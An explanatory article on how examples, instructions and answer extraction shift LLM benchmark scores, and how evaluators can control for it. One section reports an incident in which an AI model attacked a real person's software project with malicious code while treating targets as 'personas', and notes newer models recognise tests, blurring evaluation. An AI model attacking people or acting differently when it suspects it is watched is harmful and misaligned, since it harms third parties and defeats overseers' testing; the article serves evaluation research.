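# How examples, project context and other prompt material change LLM benchmark scores, and how evaluators can control for it

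## What a benchmark prompt contains

A language model benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, researchers and regulators use the scores to compare models and judge what a model can do. The software that runs a benchmark usually adds instructions and solved problems to each question, and sometimes whole documents or code files. The model responds to the whole prompt, so changing the added material can change the score by tens of points, even with the same model and questions.

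*In-context material* is everything in the model's input besides the test question. The *harness* is the software that builds the input, runs the model and passes its output to a grader. Testing a coding agent requires two kinds of harness, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the evaluation harness and the agent harness. The evaluation harness runs the tests and adds up the results, and the agent harness lets the model call tools and act over many steps.

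### One question, as the model receives it

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. In one of them, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily takings ($18). A prompt for this question can have up to seven parts, though few benchmarks use all seven.

| Part of the prompt | What it could hold for Janet's ducks |
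|---|---|
| System message | A standing direction for the whole conversation, such as "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Instruction | Solve the problem step by step |
| Solved examples | Other word problems, each with its answer |
| Supplied documents or code | Nothing here; a coding test would put parts of a software project in this slot |
| Earlier turns | Usually nothing; sometimes the solved examples, written as past exchanges |
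| The question | The eggs, the muffins, the price |
| Answer-format line | Put the answer on the last line, after the word ANSWER |

The prompt in Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, a ready-made version of the test, includes the format rule both before and after the question. It also has a note that the model need not use `\boxed`, a typesetting command that many models have learned to put around maths answers. By default, the prompt includes ten solved examples, drawn at random with a fixed seed so anyone who repeats the run gets the same ten.

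Other teams use different prompts under the same benchmark name. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reproduces a prompt from EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness that describes the model as an expert problem solver and gives eight solved examples. *Your First Task*, a tutorial for the same software, shows a template with only the word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer". *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026) uses no solved examples and a system message that describes the model as "a precise mathematician". *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) puts three solved examples before the question, formatted as a conversation in which the assistant has already given the answers. Evaluators can even change the blank line between examples. The lm-evaluation-harness *Task Configuration Reference* lists separate settings for the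 text between two examples, the text between a question and its answer, and any words the harness writes at the start of the model's reply.

GSM8K prompts don't include a document, but many other tests depend on one. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), every prompt contains definitions of the categories to look for and a narrative from which the model must extract safety information.

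### From output to grade

Suppose the model writes that 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, and ends with "ANSWER: 18". A program then has to find the answer in that text, a step called *answer extraction*. The extractor pulls out 18, and the grader marks the question correct because 18 matches the answer key.

Answer extraction can fail even when the model's answer is correct. One filter in lm-evaluation-harness takes the last number in the output. *vSkipper* (2026) describes a model that answered 594 and then stated its confidence as 95%, so the filter extracted 95. A stricter filter looks for a marker followed directly by a number, so it fails if a dollar sign comes between them. It could not extract an answer from about a fifth of the base model's outputs on 1,319 GSM8K questions.

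The harness also needs a policy for outputs it cannot read. *Stochastic Sparse Attention* counts them as wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a second language model to extract answers and, in its multiple-choice tests, excludes unreadable outputs from the score. If 1,000 questions produce 800 readable correct answers and 100 unreadable outputs, the score is 800/1,000 = 80.0% when unreadable outputs count as wrong and 800/900 = 88.9% when they are excluded.

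### Why the material changes the answer

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Nothing in a benchmark prompt alters them. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For a model with weights θ that writes from left to right, the probability of an output made of tokens y₁ to y_T, given context c and question q, is

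P(y | c, q) = p(y₁ | c, q; θ) × p(y₂ | c, q, y₁; θ) × … × p(y_T | c, q, y₁, …, y_T₋₁; θ)

The weights and the context c are the same in every factor, so a change to the context can shift the odds at every step. If eight solved examples all end with "The final answer is" and a number, the answer to the ninth problem is more likely to end that way too. An instruction to reason in steps has a further effect, because the steps become input for what follows. Once the model has written "= 9", it only has to multiply by two.

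Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this adaptation to a task through the input alone *in-context learning*. The word "learning" may overstate what happens, since they left open whether the model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one it saw in training. It is usually impossible to tell which from a benchmark score alone.

### A score has two arguments

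Let S(m, c) be the share of a benchmark's questions that model m answers correctly under context c:

S(m, c) = (questions m answers correctly under c) / (all questions)

*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports results for one diffusion language model, a type that can fill in words out of order, on the same 247 GSM8K questions under three different instructions.

| Context c | Correct answers | S(m, c) |
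|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 113 of 247 | 45.7% |
| End with the answer in a set phrase | 192 of 247 | 77.7% |
| Think step by step, then end with the set phrase | 180 of 247 | 72.9% |

All three percentages are this model's GSM8K score. The larger gap arose because the model wrote no reasoning, and a median of only four tokens, when told to give only the answer, whereas it reasoned in 96.4% of its outputs when told only how to finish. The smaller gap reversed when the model had to write in successive blocks of 32 tokens, with step-by-step prompting slightly ahead at 85.4% against 84.2%. So a comparison of two contexts holds only while the generation settings and the extraction rule stay the same. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* adds that the serving software, the hardware and the time limits can also change a score.

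The symbol c can stand for a fixed block of text or a rule for choosing text. The aviation study ran four versions of its test: no solved examples, one, a fixed set of four, and four that the software picked for each narrative by similarity from a pool of twelve. In the last version, c is the rule for picking examples, because the examples differ between narratives.

Published scores usually omit c. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards* that leaderboards and model cards (the documents that developers publish with a model) tend to record a model, a benchmark and a number. They checked 50,461 such entries for the minimum someone would need to repeat the test, and 96.5% lacked at least one item. This minimum was lenient, since for ordinary benchmarks it covered only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the limit on output length, but not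 the wording of the prompt. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences will be due to sampling noise, which the threshold doesn't account for.

The results table in OpenAI's published evaluation code, *simple-evals*, has a column for the system message, but the entry for rival companies' models is "unknown". *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every score be reported with its prompting method, and its sample card gives a GSM8K result as 85.1 with eight solved examples in the prompt. This is more informative than 85.1 alone, although eight different examples could produce a different score.

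### Wrong on average, or unstable

People care whether a model can solve the problem about Janet's ducks only as a sign of a broader ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, says that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes. The ability that a benchmark is meant to measure is its *construct*, a term from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure traits they cannot observe directly. For GSM8K, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, identify the construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task as short-answer word problems and the metric as an exact match with the key. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports the meaning that people give to a score. *Reliability*, a narrower property, is how closely repeated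 measurements agree.

A validity failure can produce a large, repeatable difference in scores. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, which trained it by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, an extractor that reads only boxed answers showed a gain of 30.6 points. Much of this gain arose because, before reinforcement learning, the model often stated its choice in a plain sentence, and the extractor missed those answers. An extractor that accepted both forms showed a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs. The other 20.8 points reflected where the answer was written. Rerunning the test would hardly have helped, because the models took the most probable token at every step, which makes repeated runs give nearly identical text.

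Lambert's team ran 14 models three times each, without deliberately changing anything between runs, to measure how much the scores varied. The standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A one-point lead on GPQA from single runs is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Averaging repeated runs makes an unstable score more precise. If the runs are independent, the average of nine GPQA runs has a standard deviation of 1.48/√9, or about 0.5 points. Averaging does not correct a score that is biased, so nine runs through the box-only extractor would give a more precise estimate of the wrong gain. Correcting that score requires finding the bias and removing it. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models that rate text on a five-point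 scale, where calibration against human ratings can correct consistent leniency but not erratic ratings.

Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Where few-shot testing came from

*Zero-shot* testing gives the model no solved examples, and *few-shot* testing gives it a small number. The few-shot score became a convention with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI presented in 2020. At the time, researchers usually prepared a model for a task by fine-tuning it, which changes the weights and typically requires thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100, as many as would fit in the model's 2,048-token window. On TriviaQA,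 a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues also thought zero-shot testing could be unfairly hard, since even a person may not know from an instruction what form the answer should take.

GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text, so it might continue a question with something other than an answer. Putting solved examples before the question makes an answer the more likely continuation. Lambert recalls that five examples became standard for MMLU and eight for GSM8K.

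Models needed examples much less once developers began to train them on instructions paired with good responses, and then on human preferences between responses. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) includes a small comparison using Google's Gemma-2-9B, with 50 questions per benchmark for the base model. The base model scored 50% on GSM8K zero-shot and 76% with three solved examples, and its MMLU score rose from 16% to 70%. The instruction-tuned version scored 86.5% on GSM8K and 74.8% on MMLU. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that, for strong recent models, solved examples on GSM8K mostly set the form of the answer.

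Evaluators moved slowly from few-shot to zero-shot testing. Lambert's team still used both in the summer of 2024, and he dates the general move to early 2025. *simple-evals* describes few-shot prompts as carryovers from base models and from models that were worse at following instructions. Inspect Evals still gives a model ten solved examples for GSM8K by default, while lm-evaluation-harness defaults to none for new tasks.

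## Deciding what context the score should assume

An evaluator has to decide what claim the score should support before choosing whether to include solved examples in the prompt. A buyer comparing two models, a company forecasting how often its chatbot will be wrong, and a safety team checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack might all use the same benchmark questions, but they need different prompts.

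### Three target scores

A *common-context score*, S(m, c₀), is the score model m gets when every model is given the same context c₀. It supports a claim such as "model A answered more of these questions than model B with this prompt", and other people can easily repeat the test. It does not show which model would do better if each had a prompt that suited it.

An *elicited score* is the best result an evaluator can get from a model by adjusting the prompt, tools and settings, a process known as *elicitation*. If C_m is the set of contexts the evaluator tried on model m, the score is

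max S(m, c), over all c in C_m

An elicited score, which comes from a prompt tuned to get the model's best performance, supports the claim that the model can do at least that well, provided the evaluator tuned the prompt on questions that aren't in the reported score. A low elicited score is weaker evidence that the model can't do better, because there may be a better prompt that nobody tried. An elicited score also doesn't predict what a person who types a hurried question will get.

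An *in-use score* averages over the contexts that real users supply. If w(c) is the share of requests that arrive with context c, the score is

Σ w(c) × S(m, c), summed over all c

A score measured with prompts written the way a product's users write them can help predict how well the model will perform for those users, as long as they keep asking in the same way and the test questions resemble theirs. It provides little evidence about the most the model can do, or about how it would perform in a product with different users.

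Suppose a tutoring company has 500 word problems like the one about Janet's ducks and is choosing between two models. The figures are invented.

| Context | Model A | Model B | Share of pupils' requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and an answer-format line | 84% | 80% | 60% |
| The same, after eight solved examples | 86% | 90% | 0% |
| The question with the rest of the worksheet pasted in | 78% | 70% | 30% |
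| The question and "just give me the answer" | 50% | 60% | 10% |

If the company takes the first row as its common context, model A leads model B by 84% to 80%. B leads on the elicited scores, by 90% to 86%. The in-use score for A is 0.6 × 84 + 0.3 × 78 + 0.1 × 50 = 78.8%, and the same weights give 75.0% for B.

A company that passes pupils' messages straight to the model should therefore prefer model A. But the company could also put the eight solved examples before every request. The shares in the last column would then no longer describe what the model receives, and the company would have to retest pasted worksheets and demands for a bare answer with the examples in place. Model A is also wrong half the time for pupils who want only the answer, which the average doesn't show.

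### When the material is part of the construct

Evaluators should include extra material in the prompt when handling it is part of the ability that the score is meant to measure. Otherwise, the material changes the score for unrelated reasons. For example, a tutoring model has to find the right problem on a crowded page, so a test of the model in use should include the pasted worksheet. A comparison of mathematical reasoning should leave it out.

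A calculator raises the same issue. The GSM8K paper gave its model a calculator because a model can reason correctly and still make arithmetic errors. Bean and colleagues would build an allowance for arithmetic errors into the benchmark, for instance by letting the model answer with an expression that the grader evaluates. Otherwise, teams that provide a calculator and teams that don't will report different scores for the same ability. But if a researcher wants to know whether a model can multiply unaided, a calculator would do the multiplication being tested.

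Solved examples that only show the model how to lay out its answer help keep formatting from affecting the score. But if the researcher wants to know how well a model picks up a task from examples, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-3, learning from those examples is part of what the score should measure.

How to score misformatted answers also depends on what the score is meant to measure. Suppose a model gets 440 of the 500 problems right but puts 30 of those answers in the wrong format. If the company's software cannot read those 30, the product's score should be 410/500 = 82.0%, but 440/500 = 88.0% is a more accurate measure of the model's mathematical ability. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that the evaluator can distinguish formatting errors from mathematical ones.

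### How benchmark papers define what they measure

An evaluator can separate the construct from nuisance factors only if someone has defined the construct. To find out how often that happens, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then removed papers that were plainly off topic, leaving 522. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, kept 445 of these and answered 21 questions about each.

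Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning the term had several possible definitions or no clear one. In 61.2% of the papers, the phenomenon combined several abilities. Long instructions in the prompt may test one of these abilities and interfere with another. Bean and colleagues warn that complex instructions can lower weaker models' scores more than those of stronger models.

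The review also suggests that few benchmark scores can be taken as measures of how models perform in actual use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside the six conferences.

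Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations from the review. The two most relevant to prompts are to define the phenomenon being measured and to measure only that phenomenon. The other six cover representative questions, reused datasets, contamination (test material that has leaked into training data), statistical comparison, error analysis and a written case for the benchmark's validity.

### Official guidance

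In July 2026, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union jointly issued *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance for third-party evaluators. It advises evaluators to always keep grading comparable by using the same criteria and graders for every model, but to decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on the evaluation's purpose. An evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of may have to adapt the prompt, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

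A grader used for every model can still favour some of them, as Lyu's extractor did by recognising only boxed answers. The Network therefore also asks evaluators to check automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample.

For in-use scores, the relevant principle is *external validity*, which is how far a test result carries over to real conditions. A test of a customer-service model, for example, should approximate customers' prompts, their style of interaction and the difficulty of their requests. The Network adds that elicitation can mean finding settings that match ordinary use instead of aiming for a model's upper limit. Either way, evaluators should record each change to the prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

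The guidance does not cover agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. It also has no formula for a test that must serve two purposes, so an evaluator who wants both a ranking and a capability estimate will usually need two runs.

The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the initial public draft came out on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. It appears to have remained a draft. The Network cited it as one in July, and in November NIST began seeking comments on another document, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

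The two documents are similar in substance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the NIST draft's principles for designing a test as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. The Network keeps the first three and covers performance optimisation in a separate section, calling it capability elicitation.

The Princeton University researchers wanted NIST to add reliability as a fifth principle. They had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents often coped with technical faults but failed when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. An average score would not show these failures, and whether they matter depends on how the agent is used. The researchers thought 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the agent's work but not when it acts alone.

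### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

Giving every model the same fixed prompt keeps the evaluator's effort out of the comparison. If a developer spends a month tuning prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, the gap between the two scores partly reflects the extra tuning. A fixed prompt also takes less work than tuning one for each model, and outsiders can rerun it.

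The trouble is that a common prompt can handicap one model more than another. Let B(m) be model m's elicited score and g(m) the number of points it loses under the common context, so that S(m, c₀) = B(m) − g(m). For models 1 and 2,

S(1, c₀) − S(2, c₀) = [B(1) − B(2)] − [g(1) − g(2)]

In the tutoring example, model A loses 2 points under the common context and model B loses 10, so A leads by (86 − 90) − (2 − 10) = −4 + 8 = 4 points. The gap between the models under the common prompt matches the gap in their elicited scores only when both lose the same amount, and an evaluator who has tried just one prompt cannot know whether they do.

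Supporters of elicitation can add that anyone who builds a product on a model will also tune the prompt, so a score from an untuned prompt understates what the product could do. But elicitation has no natural stopping point, and its result depends on the evaluator's skill and budget. The Network also warns that the process can overfit, fitting the prompt to the practice questions rather than to the ability being tested.

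Evaluators can make comparisons fairer by standardising the search for a prompt and letting the prompts themselves differ. Each model gets the same number of attempts, the same practice questions and the same hours of work. This removes the worst unfairness, but an evaluator who already knows one model's habits will still improve its prompt more in each hour. A public ranking can reasonably use a common prompt if the evaluator claims no more than the test showed. However, a common prompt is a poor choice for supporting a claim about what a model can do, unless the evaluator has checked that other prompts make little difference.

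### Testing for dangerous abilities

The case for elicitation is strongest in hazard testing, where an underestimate can do more harm than an overestimate. Underestimating a model's hacking ability may help a dangerous model reach the public without safeguards, whereas overestimating it may cause the developer to add unnecessary ones.

Refusals can easily cause the second error. In another invented example, a model faces 200 hacking exercises, refuses 80 and solves 60 of the remaining 120. If refusals count as failures, its score is 60/200 = 30%. In a context where it refuses nothing and succeeds at the same rate, it would solve 100 of the 200, or 50%. A developer that required stronger safeguards at 40% would add them after seeing the second score but not the first. The 30% may be a fair forecast for ordinary users, who meet the refusals, but it is too low for an attacker who has found a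 way round them.

This is why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models under deliberately permissive conditions. These include open internet access and the removal of some safety filters, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The Network asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice. Even a permissive test that finds nothing shows only that these testers, with these contexts and this much effort, did not get the model to produce the behavior they were testing for.

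### Prompts that reveal a test

A model may behave differently when its context suggests that it is being tested, and that suggestion can be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In a separate incident at UK AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project and referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the replays that followed, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work in the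 model's context, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. In a further evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in none. However, Anthropic's later models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Excluding the runs in which a model mentions a test would not separate the two, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. They advise evaluators to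 treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

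## Whether to give solved examples, and how answers are read

Solved examples can change a score in three ways. They show the model what form its answer should take, and they can clarify what the question requires. They also lead the model to reason in the style of whoever wrote them, which may be better or worse than its own. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these effects, so an evaluator who sees a score rise from 60% to 75% after adding examples doesn't yet know whether the model solved more problems.

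### Zero to sixteen examples on GSM8K

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated some of these effects in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. (CoT, or chain of thought, is reasoning that a model writes before its answer.) They tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mathstral-7B, which Mistral tuned for mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model answered GSM8K's test questions with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples in the prompt. They drew the examples, with their human-written solutions, at random from GSM8K's training questions and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

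GSM8K's solutions end with four hash signs and the answer. One of the two extractors looked for the last place where that pattern occurred in the model's output. The other asked the model to state its final answer as a single number. Both worked on the same solutions, so any difference between their scores comes from how they read the answers. These are the results for Qwen:

| Examples | Accuracy, fixed pattern | Outputs with no valid answer | Accuracy among valid answers | Accuracy, prompted extractor |
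|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.9% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 85.0% | 84.5% |

The fourth column divides the share of outputs with a right answer by the share containing the pattern. With one example, that is 3.0% divided by 3.5%, or 85.7%. This column stays roughly flat as examples are added, and so does the prompted extractor's. The sixteen examples mostly taught Qwen to write hash signs, but the fixed-pattern scores alone would suggest that its arithmetic had improved.

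A written instruction about the answer format fixed this much more efficiently. With the instruction and one example, the share of invalid answers fell from 96.5% to 0.7%. But the instruction may have lowered the score, since the prompted extractor gave 83.4% with it and 86.9% without it.

There is little sign here that the prompted extractor inflates scores by giving the model a second chance to work out the answer, although it could in principle. With eight examples, over 99% of Mathstral's outputs contained the expected pattern, and both extractors gave a score of 73.0%.

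### What the examples did to the reasoning

Pushkin and colleagues also tried examples that each model had solved itself, keeping only those with correct answers. The next table compares the eight-example prompts, all using the prompted extractor, with two prompts that have no examples.

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
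| The question, with "Let's think step by step" starting the reply | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight examples from the dataset | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Eight examples solved by the model | 83.3% | 89.4% | 75.8% |
| Eight examples solved by the model after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

Mathstral's score fell by about ten points when the prompt included the dataset's examples. Its best score with them, across every number of examples and both extractors, was 74.2%. The most likely cause is the style of the human-written solutions, which Mathstral imitated instead of using its own. Unreadable answers can't explain the loss, since there were hardly any. The presence of eight examples can't explain it either, because eight of Mathstral's own solutions lowered its score by only half a point. Pushkin and colleagues describe the effect of examples as a trade-off between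 guidance and distraction, in which a model that already reasons well gains little from the guidance and still has to adapt to someone else's format.

Their case is weaker for Qwen. They write that Qwen reached no more than 83.4% with dataset examples, but their table shows 87.6% with four examples and the prompted extractor. That is 1.0 point below the score with the bare question, whereas their text implies a gap of 5.2 points. The sampling error of a single GSM8K score near 88% is about 0.9 points, so it is hard to say that the examples hurt Qwen at all.

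Llama, by contrast, gained more than ten points from dataset examples, but slightly more from five words at the start of its reply. Pushkin and colleagues print one of its answers to a bare question, about mixing two fruit drinks. Llama started with "16 liters", reached the correct figure of 15 midway through its working, then continued and ended at 16 again. The researchers chose this problem to bring out the contrast with Mathstral, but it illustrates how the examples probably helped, by getting Llama to do the working before it gave an answer. The comparison also shows why a zero-shot test of this kind of model needs an instruction to reason. Without one, evaluators would credit the examples with a gain that a short phrase can produce as well.

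The experiment gives clear evidence that examples teach a format and impose a style of reasoning. It provides little evidence on whether they also clarify the task, because what to work out is already clear from a school word problem.

### Better examples and weaker models

Randomly chosen examples may be a poor test of how much examples can help. Cheng and colleagues compared several published methods for selecting examples, most of which retrieve ones suited to the test question. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. They first found the same reading problem in OpenCompass, a widely used harness, which took the last number in the output as the answer and so misread boxed answers when the model had no examples to imitate. After they corrected this, zero-shot scores on GSM8K rose above few-shot scores.

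They then blanked out parts of the examples, still using the uncorrected extractor. Replacing the questions and solutions with "xxx" but keeping the closing phrase "So the answer is" kept some of the gain. Replacing that phrase too returned the score to the zero-shot level. This is good evidence that the apparent gain came largely from the format of the answer.

With corrected grading, the stronger models mostly scored no higher with eight selected examples than with none. When Cheng and colleagues varied the number of examples, the few gains they found were around 0.2 points. Examples helped some small or old models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. Since the grading no longer depended on format, the examples probably gave these models reasoning steps they couldn't produce unaided.

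Cheng and colleagues go further and suggest that strong models largely ignore the examples. Replacing half the words in them often made little difference to accuracy, which supports this. But their count of errors for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K's 1,319 questions points the other way:

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong both with and without examples | 91 |
| Wrong only without examples | 92 |
| Wrong only with eight examples | 91 |

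The model made 183 errors without examples and 182 with them, for scores of 86.1% and 86.2%. Yet when the examples were added, 92 wrong answers became right and 91 right answers became wrong, a change on 183 questions, or 13.9% of the test. The model therefore didn't ignore the examples, but their effects on individual questions happened to cancel out in the total. An evaluator who cares about particular questions, such as the ones a safety decision rests on, can't infer from nearly equal scores that the choice of prompt made no difference.

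### Newer models and other tasks

The models in these two studies are small or old by late-2026 standards. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the GSM8K experiment on this year's frontier models, so the evidence about newer models comes from other tasks and is mixed.

In one test the examples made almost no difference. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked GPT-5 to predict which of two research ideas would do better, with either no examples or the same three before every question. Adding the examples changed its accuracy from 57.65% to 57.89% at the low reasoning setting, from 59.61% to 59.03% at medium, and from 61.10% to 60.41% at high. Without examples, moving from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 3.45 points, five times the largest change from adding examples.

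Base models still depend on examples much more. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a new base model, uses five examples for most benchmarks, one for code, and none for its hardest reasoning tests. It happens to include LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, both ways:

| Base model | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
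| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4% | 34.7% |

Three models that score about the same when given one solved example are up to 26 points apart without it. The example may not account for the whole gap, because the sampling settings also differed. Only the one-example test always used the most probable token. Yandex left a fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, out of the zero-shot reasoning comparison because it scored close to zero with every setting they tried. With one example it solved 38.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems, so its zero-shot score is a very poor measure of whether it can program.

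The strongest evidence in favour of examples comes from images. For *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made 506 multiple-choice questions from labelled electron microscope images of materials. GPT-4o scored 52.17% with no examples and 73.52% with sixteen, a gain of 108 questions, far too many to be chance. Lai and colleagues think the examples helped some models draw on specialist knowledge and recognise patterns. A labelled picture can also show what a category looks like, which is hard to describe in an instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini also improved, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent and Qwen2.5-VL-32B got notably worse.

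Examples also matter when nothing else in the prompt defines the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), fruit names stand for points on a graph, and the model has to name the point two steps to the right. The system message for the closed models said only to complete the pattern with one of the allowed words. With reasoning off, GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% once it had 32 examples. Without examples, even a very able model might well score low, since it would have to guess which pattern to complete.

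Solved examples helped some models and hurt others on a test of everyday logic. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) asked 28 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether one can "defeasibly infer" that Tweety flies from the facts that birds fly and Tweety is a bird. "Defeasibly" means that the conclusion is reasonable but open to exceptions, and a model that takes it to mean strict proof will often answer no. Claude 3 Haiku scored 50.83% without examples, about what guessing would get, and gained 25.08 points with them. Llama 2 Chat 7B gained 28.74 points. Claude 3 Opus dropped 6.81 points from 96.51%, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped 10.29. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that the examples explained default reasoning to models that hadn't grasped it and added noise for some that had.

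In the same study, adding "think step by step" lowered accuracy by 11.14 points on average among models that scored above 75% zero-shot, often because the models began to treat "birds fly" as a claim about every bird. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) found in *TextReasoningBench* that the prompt typically added 1 to 3% for larger models when classifying texts. So although the phrase raised Llama's score on GSM8K, it can make little difference or reduce accuracy on tasks where a model's first answer is usually right.

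### When the model copies the example

Solved examples can lower the scores of reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, even when the examples are relevant and the solutions detailed. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models in *From Harm to Help*. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a large collection and supplied solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model at the time. All five models did worse with the examples than without them, including two that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. AIME has only 30 problems, so the smaller drops are weak evidence by themselves, but scores also fell by 4 to 8% with three examples on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

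Wang and colleagues found in the outputs that models sometimes treated the test question as if it were the example, copying intermediate steps and sometimes the answer. In other cases the model misapplied the example. One test problem asked for ways to fill a row of chairs so that nobody had an occupied chair on both sides, which rules out three adjacent people. The example was about forbidden pairs, and the model ruled out any two adjacent people. Accuracy partly recovered when the model wrote its reasoning with the example in view and then answered without it, but it remained below the score with no example. A longer procedure, in which the model first compared the two problems and drew out general advice, raised GPT-4.1's AIME score from 34.0% to 48.0%. The examples therefore contained useful information, but simply pasting them into the prompt was a poor way to provide it.

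*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop on a much easier task. Models read the commentary on a penalty shootout and named the winner, sometimes under odd rules such as a point for every miss. Adding three examples to the prompt lowered the average score of 14 models from 94.6% to 81.8%. Part of the drop may come from the design, because the questions in the few-shot test came from the half that models had found hardest in the zero-shot test. This explanation is less convincing for DeepSeek-R1, which had answered every zero-shot question correctly and scored between 88% and 98% with examples, depending on the rules. Albright and colleagues don't report how many answers were unreadable, and Qwen's 3.0% on GSM8K is a reason to check that before calling the drop a failure of reasoning.

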